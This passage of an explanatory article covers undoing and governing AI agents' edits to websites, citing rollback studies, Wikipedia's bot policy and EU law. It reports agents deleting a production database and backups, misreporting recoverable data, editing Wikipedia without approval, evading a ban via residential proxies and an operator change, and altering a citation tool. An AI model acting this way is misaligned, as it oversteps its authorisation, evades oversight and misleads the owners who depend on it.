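But the owner has to revoke the right credential, which Cline's team failed to do. Changing the account's login password doesn't stop an agent that uses an Application Password, which is a separate credential. If she connected the agent through OAuth, she has to remove that connection. Even then, some services keep accepting a token they have already issued until it expires. She can check that the agent has lost access by asking it to make a trivial edit, which should fail.

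Revoking an agent's access does not undo what it has already set up. WordPress, for example, will still publish a post that the agent scheduled, and a plugin it installed will keep running. An agent with the Administrator role could also have created a second account, so whoever revokes its access should check the list of users.

### Asking the agent to repair its own mistake

Stopping an agent can leave a job half done, and the agent may seem the obvious one to fix it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a closely related skill, recovering when something goes wrong mid-task. In the main experiment, a server made the change an agent had asked for, but the server's reply never arrived. Suppose an agent refunds a customer €40 and gets no reply. If it sends the request again, the customer may get €80.

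The agents completed 83.5 percent of tasks when nothing went wrong. When a reply went missing, they recovered in only 46.7 percent of the trials where they had shown they could do the task. Agents that simply tried again duplicated a change in 53.3 percent of all trials.

A standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. The agents always recovered on the three tasks where the server supported such keys, but on five tasks with no protection against repeats, trying again caused a duplicate every time. The main experiment used two small Llama models, but Sah and colleagues found that newer commercial models showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

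*Atomix* (2026) tested software that handles recovery outside the model by retrying failed calls, reversing unwanted effects and removing duplicates. In a simulated shop where 30 percent of calls failed, agents with this software finished 57 percent of tasks cleanly, compared with 0 to 7 percent for six alternatives. Each figure comes from only 30 tasks. Even with the software, 43 percent of tasks were left unfinished or needing cleanup, so the bakery's owner would be wise to check any repair herself.

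### Separating the agent's edits from the owner's

Suppose the owner edited 12 pages on the day of the mistake, and the agent edited 40 others through her account. If the log records only the account name, all 52 edits appear to be hers. Reversing all of them would undo her own work, and she may not remember which 12 pages she edited. If each entry also records the agent and the task, she can immediately pick out the agent's 40 edits.

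*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) explains how permission systems lose information about who was involved in an action. A person may instruct one agent, which passes part of the work to a second agent, which calls a tool. Existing systems keep only one member of that chain, typically the most recent caller. When an agent uses a person's WordPress account, the site instead records the person but not the agent. Tallam proposes keeping the whole chain and has tested the core of the design, but not with live agents.

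WordPress.com keeps an Activity Log "with full attribution", according to Webhosting.today's *WordPress.com gives AI agents write access to your site* (2026). That phrase does not make clear whether an entry names the agent or only the account. An owner can check by having her agent fix a typo and then reading the log entry.

In its March announcement, reposted by 365 Community as *Your AI agent can now create, edit, and manage content on WordPress.com*, WordPress.com also suggested that owners "just ask your AI agent for a list of changes it has made." Asking the agent is convenient after a successful task but risky after a failed one. Replit's agent was wrong about whether a customer could recover his data, and an agent in a new conversation may have no record of the old one.

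The plugin *Agent Abilities for MCP* logs every call, including those it refuses, and writes the entry before running the call. The entry exists even if the call crashes the site, but an entry written in advance can show only what the agent requested. An old bug in the plugin published posts that agents had submitted as drafts, and a record of the requests would have listed those posts as drafts. A useful log also includes the result and the old value, because an owner who knows only that a setting changed can't tell what to change it back to. The owner should also keep a copy of the log off the site, where an agent with broad access can't alter it.

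### What WordPress can restore

WordPress saves a revision when someone updates a post or page, so an owner can compare versions and restore an earlier one. It also saves revisions of synced patterns, and of templates and global styles changed in the site editor. By default, a revision covers only the title, text and excerpt, so restoring one doesn't bring back a featured image that the agent replaced or a category it removed. An agent that writes directly to the database, as Novamira allows, bypasses the revision system.

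| What the agent did | What WordPress keeps | What the owner may still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote a page or synced pattern | Revisions | Featured image, categories, web address |
| Deleted a post, page or comment | A copy in the trash, normally for 30 days | Everything after that, including a post's revisions |
| Deleted an image | On WordPress.com, a copy in the trash for 30 days; on self-hosted sites, nothing by default | The file |
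| Deleted a category or tag | Nothing | The label and the list of posts that had it |
| Changed a site setting | Nothing | The old value |
| Edited a theme or plugin file on the server | Nothing | The old code |

Recreating a deleted WordPress category doesn't put the old posts back in it. If an agent deletes "Gluten-free" from a site with 80 gluten-free recipes, WordPress removes the label from all 80. The owner can create a new category with that name in seconds, but somebody has to work out which recipes had the label.

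The owner can replace a theme file with a fresh copy from the developer, though this also removes any changes her web designer made to it. Agencies often avoid this problem by keeping theme code in Git. She needs a backup to restore settings and categories.

### Backups that the agent can't reach

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. At PocketOS, they could. A WordPress plugin that saves backups on the site's own server has a similar weakness, because an agent that can run PHP there can delete both the site and its backups. A copy stored with a different company is safer, provided the site doesn't store a password that can be used to delete that copy.

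Restoring an entire backup can also erase wanted changes made after it. Suppose a shop that takes three orders an hour makes a backup at 4 a.m., an agent breaks the product categories at 10 a.m. and the owner notices at 3 p.m. A full restoration would repair the categories but erase 11 hours of orders, or 33 in total. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested this with 300 tasks in which a program had to reverse one change and keep a later one. Restoring a full snapshot failed all 300 because a snapshot doesn't contain changes made after it.

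Restoring only the damaged objects is usually better than restoring the whole backup. Finding a clean copy may require checking backups from several dates. After the Essential Plugin attack, Austin Ginder extracted one configuration file from eight backups and compared the sizes, as he describes on Anchor.host. The file was 3,345 bytes on the morning of 6 April and 9,540 bytes a day later, so he knew to trust the earlier copy. Restoring a full backup from March would have recovered a clean configuration file but also brought back the plugin with its dormant backdoor.

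### Undoing a whole task

If an agent has changed 40 pages, two settings and a menu, the owner would want to reverse all the changes with one command. Researchers have given this relatively little attention. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, calls rollback "the rarest capability".

Cordon treats a whole task as one unit. The agent works on a temporary copy of the files, and its outgoing messages wait in a queue. When the task is complete, the system checks it as a whole and then either applies or discards everything. Chen and colleagues compared this with Git in 15 trials of five scripted failures, checking after each rollback whether the work could continue.

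| Method | Median rollback time | Stray changes left (median) | Work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.2 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11.0 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.7 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git restore failed because it ignores untracked files. The more thorough Git method removed those files but didn't repair a changed file permission. Cordon's main drawback is the delay it adds earlier, while the agent is working. In a separate test on 45 risky tasks, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds (22.7 percent) when a person had to approve each one.

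These rollbacks are fast partly because the changes have not yet reached the real files. Rolling them back is like discarding a draft on a website. Once the system has applied a change or sent a message, it keeps a record to help with repairs but can't undo the effect.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for undoing changes that an agent has already made to a database. The system saves the old values before each change and records which rows the agent added. To undo a task, it goes through the changes in reverse order, restoring the old values and deleting the added rows. It refuses any request it couldn't reverse. After a rollback, it gives the agent the system's current state, because the agent's history still includes the undone changes.

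This added about 3 percent to the time for 50 database tasks. Guo and colleagues did not measure how often the rollback restored the right data, and they assume that nobody else is editing the same records, which is not true in a live shop. If an agent wrongly changes the stock of a cake from 10 to 8 and a customer then buys one, the correct figure after the repair is 9, but the system would restore 10.

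### Which repairs may run without approval

A repair also changes a live system and can make matters worse, but when customers can't use the service, waiting for a person prolongs the outage. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes GuardedAct, a rule for deciding which repairs an AI system may carry out alone. The rule is designed for cloud services made up of many small, connected programs.

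A language model first proposes several repairs from a list of five types. The system tries each one on a simplified copy of the service and estimates its reach, *B*. To do this, it looks at every program within three connections of the target, multiplies the program's traffic by the share of the simulated time in which it performs badly, and adds up the results. It then calculates a confidence score:

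RC = 1 − (*B*/*B*max) × (1 − *r*)

Here *B*max is the largest reach among the repairs proposed for the same incident, and *r* is how easily someone can reverse that type of repair, from 0 to 1. If RC is at least 0.6, the system goes ahead. Otherwise it asks a person. Solving for reach gives the point at which each type of repair needs approval:

| Repair | *r* | Runs alone if *B*/*B*max is at most |
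|---|---|---|
| Restart a program | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Stop sending it new work | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Move traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Limit incoming requests | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Restore an earlier configuration | 0.90 | 1 (any reach) |

Restoring a configuration always scores at least 0.9, so it would pass even if an operator raised the threshold to 0.9, the strictest setting the researchers tried.

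There is a reasonable case for letting an agent restore an earlier configuration without approval during a serious outage. The earlier configuration worked before, switching back is quick, and a rollback can do little further harm to a service that is already down for everyone. It is much harder to justify when most of the service still works. Suppose an agency's agent responds to one client's complaint by restoring last week's version of the theme on all 200 sites. If somebody had fixed a security hole in the theme since then, the rollback would reopen it on every site. The agency could put the newer theme back in a minute, but that wouldn't remove an attacker who had already got in. The remedy, as with WPVibe's rule for edits, is a fixed limit on how widely an agent can roll back changes without a person's approval.

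A fixed ceiling would also stop *B*max from depending on what else the model proposes. Without one, a single proposal with a very wide reach can make the others look safe. Suppose a restart has a reach of 4 and the widest proposal has a reach of 10. The restart scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64 and runs without approval. If the wider proposal were removed, the same restart would have the largest reach on the list, score 0.10 and need approval.

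Cai and colleagues tested the rule on a sample social network with 30 running components. They caused five kinds of fault, such as a memory leak and a wrong setting, 100 times each, and compared GuardedAct with three simpler methods:

| | Model acts directly | Fixed rules | Model limited to five repair types | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service recovered within 5 minutes | 64% | 66% | 78% | 87.4% |
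| Healthy programs harmed | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Rollback worked when needed | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

More than half of the reduction in harm came from limiting the model to five types of repair, before any simulation or scoring. This is encouraging for small sites, which can set up a short list of permitted operations much more easily than a simulated copy of the system. The average recovery time probably leaves out the minutes a real reviewer would need for the 35 percent of actions that required review.

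The results don't show whether wide configuration rollbacks are safe, because they aren't broken down by type of repair. The experiment also covers only one application and five faults that the researchers chose. The simulation assumes a complete map of how the programs depend on each other. If the diagnosis is mistaken, the system can still approve a harmless-looking repair to the wrong program.

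### What remains after the repair

Even a perfect restoration changes only the site's own records. The server or a CDN may keep serving a saved copy of the incorrect page until someone clears it, and the owner can't clear the copies in her visitors' browsers. If the mistake went out by email, she has to send subscribers a correction. If a business directory copied the wrong phone number from her contact page, she has to ask the directory to change it.

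Search engines also keep showing an old title or description until they revisit the page. After an attack, they may list spam pages that the owner never knew about. Wordfence's *Increase In Malware Sightings on GoDaddy Managed Hosting* (2022) warned owners that they might have to remove such results separately after cleaning a site. After the Essential Plugin attack, the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions (2026) recommended that owners check Google Search Console, a free tool for site owners, for fake pages and request their removal.

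That attack also shows that a repair can look complete while harmful code keeps running. WordPress.org's forced update did not change the configuration file, so on sites the attacker had already reached, code in that file kept producing spam links and fake pages. It showed them only to Google's crawler, the program that reads pages for the search engine, so owners who checked their own sites saw nothing wrong. The added code began on the same line as an ordinary instruction, so someone skimming the file could easily miss it. The Next Web doubted that many small businesses would know how to inspect the file.

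An owner in that position needs to check the site from outside as well as from her own browser. Search Console can show her the version of a page Google received, and her host can compare the site's files with a backup from before the attack. If the configuration file has grown by about 6,000 bytes and nobody remembers editing it, updating the plugin again won't help.

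## Who is responsible, and what rules apply

When an AI agent damages a site, repairs take time and the site sometimes loses customers. The agent can't compensate anyone for these losses, and nobody can sue it because it isn't a legal person. A person or company has to take responsibility for the edit, and as many as six parties may have contributed to it.

| Party | What it controls | How it can contribute to a harmful edit |
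|---|---|---|
| Person who gives the instruction | The wording of the task and any approval | An employee approves a footer edit without asking which sites use the footer |
| Site owner | Which agent gets access, and through which account | An owner lets an agent use her Administrator account to update opening hours |
| Agency or host | Shared themes, servers and backups | An agency runs 200 clients' sites on one theme file |
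| Author of the connecting tool | What each call does | A plugin publishes a post that the agent asked it to save as a draft |
| Platform | Which requests it accepts and whether anyone can undo them | Railway deleted PocketOS's database immediately, along with the attached backups |
| Model developer | How readily the model guesses or obeys planted text | The PocketOS agent guessed that a deletion would affect only staging |

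People outside these six usually deal with only one of them. A patient who can't find the dentist's address complains to the dentist, the dentist complains to the agency, and the agency may try to recover its costs from the tool's maker.

A business is unlikely to escape a complaint about false information by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a British Columbia tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and it concerned a chatbot that answers questions rather than an agent that edits pages. But the reasoning applies at least as well to a false statement that an agent has published on a page.

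### What contracts settle

Contracts determine how the six parties divide the loss. Terms of service commonly make the account holder responsible for whatever happens through her account and limit what the company owes her. Consumer law in many countries restricts such terms.

A toolmaker can shift responsibility to its customers by restricting how they use the tool, as Novamira does with its PHP-running plugin. A customer who ignored those restrictions, ran the plugin on a live shop and lost orders would have a weak claim against the company, even if the agent made the mistake.

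Agent providers can shift responsibility to users by giving them the final decision. Anthropic, for example, tells people who connect Claude to WordPress.com that they confirm every change. This is fair if users see an accurate request and have time to read it, but much less fair if the request omits a deletion that only the tool's developer knows about, or if an automated check approves the action for them.

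Such terms don't cover cases like the dentist's footer, where the dentist asked for a new link and the agency's employee approved it, but the other 199 clients did not agree to the change. Only the clients' contracts with the agency can settle who pays when one client's request breaks another client's site, so the agency should address this in those contracts before it connects an agent.

### How Wikipedia controls bots

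Wikipedia has allowed automated programs, or bots, to edit its articles since 2002, and its rules make a named person responsible for each bot. Wikipedia treats bots more strictly than people because, according to its bot policy, bots can edit far faster, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and they can cause severe disruption if they malfunction.

A bot goes through these steps on English Wikipedia:

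1. **Application.** The operator, who must be an editor in good standing with experience of the task, states exactly what the bot will do and links to discussions showing that other editors want it done.
2. **Trial.** A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically experienced volunteers, usually allows a short trial. The operator checks the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes.
3. **Approval.** The group approves the bot for that task only. A completely new task usually needs another application.
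4. **Operation.** The bot edits from its own account, whose name shows that it is automated and whose page identifies the operator.

An editor quoted in the policy compares bot approval to a driving licence, which doesn't allow the holder to run people over. The operator is still responsible for repairing any damage the bot causes.

Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a bot normally shouldn't exceed 20 edits a minute without explicit approval, and unless its task is urgent, it should also run slowly enough for people to review its edits. The second rule can be much stricter. If checking an edit takes 20 seconds, one person can check three a minute, so a bot making 20 edits a minute would keep nearly seven reviewers busy. The hypothetical agent that made 600 edits an hour would be at half the 20-edit limit, but one reviewer couldn't keep up with it.

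Many bots have a stop button on their user page, which other editors should try first if something goes wrong. A bot can also check a particular wiki page before it acts and stop if somebody has changed its text. If neither works, editors can ask an administrator to block the account. Any administrator may block an unapproved bot without waiting for a discussion.

Wikipedia's rules are stricter where a mistake would do more harm. Only an administrator may operate a bot with administrator rights, and the bot normally loses those rights if its operator does. Wikipedia also protects many of its most widely used templates so that only administrators and trusted template editors can change them. This protection restricts editing according to how much of the site a change would affect, which WordPress's roles do only roughly.

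Under the policy, unsupervised bots shouldn't make changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling and grammar. This restriction would exclude much of the work that people now give to agents. The policy allows exceptions if the operator can show that the bot will make no false corrections, or if the community accepts a certain error rate, as it does for bots that remove vandalism. A language model can handle context much better than an older bot, but its operator would still find it hard to show that it will make no false corrections.

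### AI agents on Wikipedia in 2026

An unusual case tested the policy in March. An account called TomWikiAssist edited articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several new ones. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who review new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an agent built on Claude and OpenClaw, the program that the unauthorised Cline release had installed on developers' computers.

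The agent added a statement to its user page that it took responsibility for checking its content. The statement was worth little, because nobody can make an agent repair anything once its operator has switched it off. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* reports, citing the agent's own blog, that somebody had told the agent to edit Wikipedia but it chose the articles and made the changes without human approval. If that is true, the operator gave it an open-ended instruction and did not supervise it.

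To stop the agent, one editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude and make it stop responding. The Wikipedian reports that this worked the first time but failed about a week later, and that an editor found evidence in the public code that the operator had changed the agent in between. Editors also blocked the account. Wikipedia's own software enforces a block, so the operator couldn't remove it by changing the agent. The agent could still write on its own talk page, where it posted a complaint about an editor's conduct, until Wikipedia withdrew that permission too.

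Finding the operator was harder. The agent volunteered a full name, but agents can invent names, and Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing other editors' identities. The bot policy avoids this problem for approved bots by having operators identify their own Wikipedia accounts, but that doesn't cover operators who never apply for approval.

Some editors argued that the existing rules on bot-like editing already covered agents. Others replied that an agent could avoid rules aimed at speed by editing at a human pace. The policy covers fully automated editing at any speed, so TomWikiAssist needed approval however slowly it worked. But high speed is one of the easiest ways to notice an unapproved bot, so a slow agent is harder to detect. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear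 to come from home internet connections. The account shut down, and Wikipedia blocked it.

That month, English Wikipedia also changed its rules on AI-written text. Its guideline had banned only articles that a language model wrote from scratch. Editors overwhelmingly supported a wider ban that also covers text added to existing articles, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). The proposer, Ilyas Lebleu, cited AI agents as one reason. Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, and Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026) says they may also use one for translation.

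Bots have to follow Wikipedia's guidelines, so an agent that writes article text could no longer qualify for approval, however well its trial went. An agent that only repairs broken links or updates category names presumably still could. *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Jimmy Wales took a similar position in June. Wales said newer models invent facts less often but that the problem remained "very, very bad".

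Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that in October the Wikimedia Foundation attributed another set of unapproved edits to agents operated by OpenAI. Almost all of the edits were tests in sandboxes, which are practice pages. A few changed the configuration of a citation tool, which the Foundation believes the agents meant to use to fetch data from other websites. The Foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

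The Foundation said nobody had sought the approvals that bots need. English Wikipedia's policy does let operators make a very small number of test edits in a sandbox without approval, so some of these edits might have been acceptable as a deliberate test, but the changes to the citation tool would not have been.

If the Foundation is right, OpenAI both developed the models and operated the agents, so responsibility is unusually concentrated in this case. Khaleej Times' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits* (2026) quotes OpenAI as appreciating the "detailed findings" and says the company was working with the Foundation to analyse the activity. Selena Deckelmann, who runs the Foundation's technology, argues that AI companies should make their agents easy for website owners to identify, so that owners can choose how to deal with them. At present, the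 burden of investigating falls on the owners.

### What a company could copy

A company could adopt much of this system without any volunteers. It could give each agent its own account and a named operator, approve one task at a time, and start with a trial in which someone checks every edit. Wikipedia also withdraws a bot's approval when neither the bot nor its operator has been active for two years. A company could copy this rule, though a few months would be a more sensible limit for a business, and an agent should lose its access when the employee responsible for it leaves.

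It is harder for a business to match the number of people who watch Wikipedia. Volunteers check every new article, and anyone can see a bot's edits and complain about them, which is how people discovered TomWikiAssist within days. A bakery's customers can see a wrong phone number but can't see what it replaced, and few will report it. A business has to use automated checks or pay somebody to look.

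Public discussion also takes time. Wikipedia can usually wait, since nobody loses money if a bot takes two weeks to rename a category, but a shop may need a price corrected within the hour. An agency could keep the full procedure for shared themes and plugins, and give standing approval to small edits on single pages.

### Official guidance

Official work on agents is also moving towards linking an agent's account to a responsible person. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft plan for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST wants to build a demonstration with commercially available technology and turn the results into a practical guide for companies, according to *Shaping the future of AI security* by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

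For write access, the most important part of the project concerns records. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would examine ways to trace each action to the agent's own identity and "ultimately to the human authority responsible for delegating those permissions." When an agent works through its owner's WordPress account, the site records the agent's actions as the owner's. TomWikiAssist had a visible account, but nobody could reliably connect it to a person.

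NIST intends to adapt existing standards such as OAuth, which WordPress plugins already use to connect agents, so small sites might benefit without installing anything new. The paper is not binding, since it only proposes a project and asks for comments. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk by one of the paper's authors, reports more than 600 formal responses. The talk, on next steps, was scheduled for 10 November, nine months after the paper came out.

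OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, published a top ten for AI agents in December 2025. The list includes attackers redirecting an agent's goals, agents misusing legitimate tools, abuse of identities and privileges, and failures that spread from one system to another. Following it is voluntary. A small business may find the list most useful when buying software, because it can ask a plugin's maker how the product deals with each risk. If the seller puts its answers into the contract, they become binding.

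### Laws that apply

Few laws mention agents that edit websites, but several apply to the consequences. The EU's rules are the most detailed.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers companies that sell software in the EU, including makers of commercial plugins. Its reporting duties begin on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of its other requirements. Under Article 14, a manufacturer must report a vulnerability in its product once it learns that attackers are exploiting it, and must also report severe incidents that affect the product's security. It must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, and must also inform affected users. The Act doesn't allow fines against small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline, which will matter to many plugin makers.

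This duty appears to cover the malicious copies of Rank Math SEO PRO that customers downloaded in October, if the vendor sells to customers in the EU. It would not cover an update that breaks contact links on 200 sites, because that fault doesn't affect security. The duty applies whether a person or an agent wrote the code. It doesn't apply to free software that earns its makers no money, or to site owners who only use a plugin.

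The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes certain uses of AI in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Updating a bakery's website isn't one of those uses, so the oversight duties won't apply to the bakery's agent when they take effect. But an agent that chose which people saw the bakery's vacancies might be covered, because the high-risk uses include placing targeted job advertisements.

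From 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act as adopted requires disclosure of AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. A publisher is exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A local news site that lets an agent publish without human review would lose the exemption and have to label the articles. Opening hours are unlikely to count as a matter of public interest.

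The site owner also has duties under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A personal data breach under the GDPR includes accidental loss or destruction, so an agent that deletes a European shop's customer records can cause a breach even if nobody else sees them. The shop must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Recovering the data two days later, as PocketOS did, might reduce the harm but wouldn't by itself remove the duty to assess and record what happened.

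A new Product Liability Directive also treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026 and lets people claim compensation when a defective product causes injury, property damage or the loss of private data. Companies can't use it to recover lost sales, so most businesses in this field will still have to rely on their contracts.

### Decisions for named people

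None of these laws determines who in a business makes the daily decisions about an agent, so the organisation has to assign them itself, preferably before the agent's first task. The table shows who might make three of these decisions in a bakery and in the agency with 200 client sites.

| Decision | Bakery | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants write access | The owner | A named manager, for one task and one group of sites at a time |
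| Who approves changes to shared objects | The owner, with her web designer for templates | The developer who maintains the shared theme |
| Who can stop the agent | The owner and someone on every shift | Anyone on duty |

The agency shouldn't let the employee who passed on a client's request also approve a change to the shared theme. That employee is thinking about one client, whereas the developer knows who else uses the file. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recommends senior review for AI-assisted changes that affect revenue or customers. It would be better to require review for all changes that affect revenue or customers, whether or not AI was used, because the costliest of Amazon's outages in March came from a change that one person could make without AI.

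More people should be allowed to stop an agent than to start one. A needless stop delays work, but an agent that nobody on duty is allowed to stop may repeat the same mistake all night. The person responsible for each decision also needs a deputy to cover for them when they are on holiday.

The person named as responsible needs the permissions to stop the agent. In WordPress, an employee with the Editor role can't disable the agent's account, and giving every employee the Administrator role would create a larger risk. The bakery could use Wikipedia's method instead. Before each edit, the program that carries out the agent's edits checks that a private page on the site contains the word "on". An Editor who sees something wrong can stop the edits by changing the word to "off". The check has to be in the program rather than in the agent's instructions, because an agent that has misunderstood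 its task may also ignore the page.
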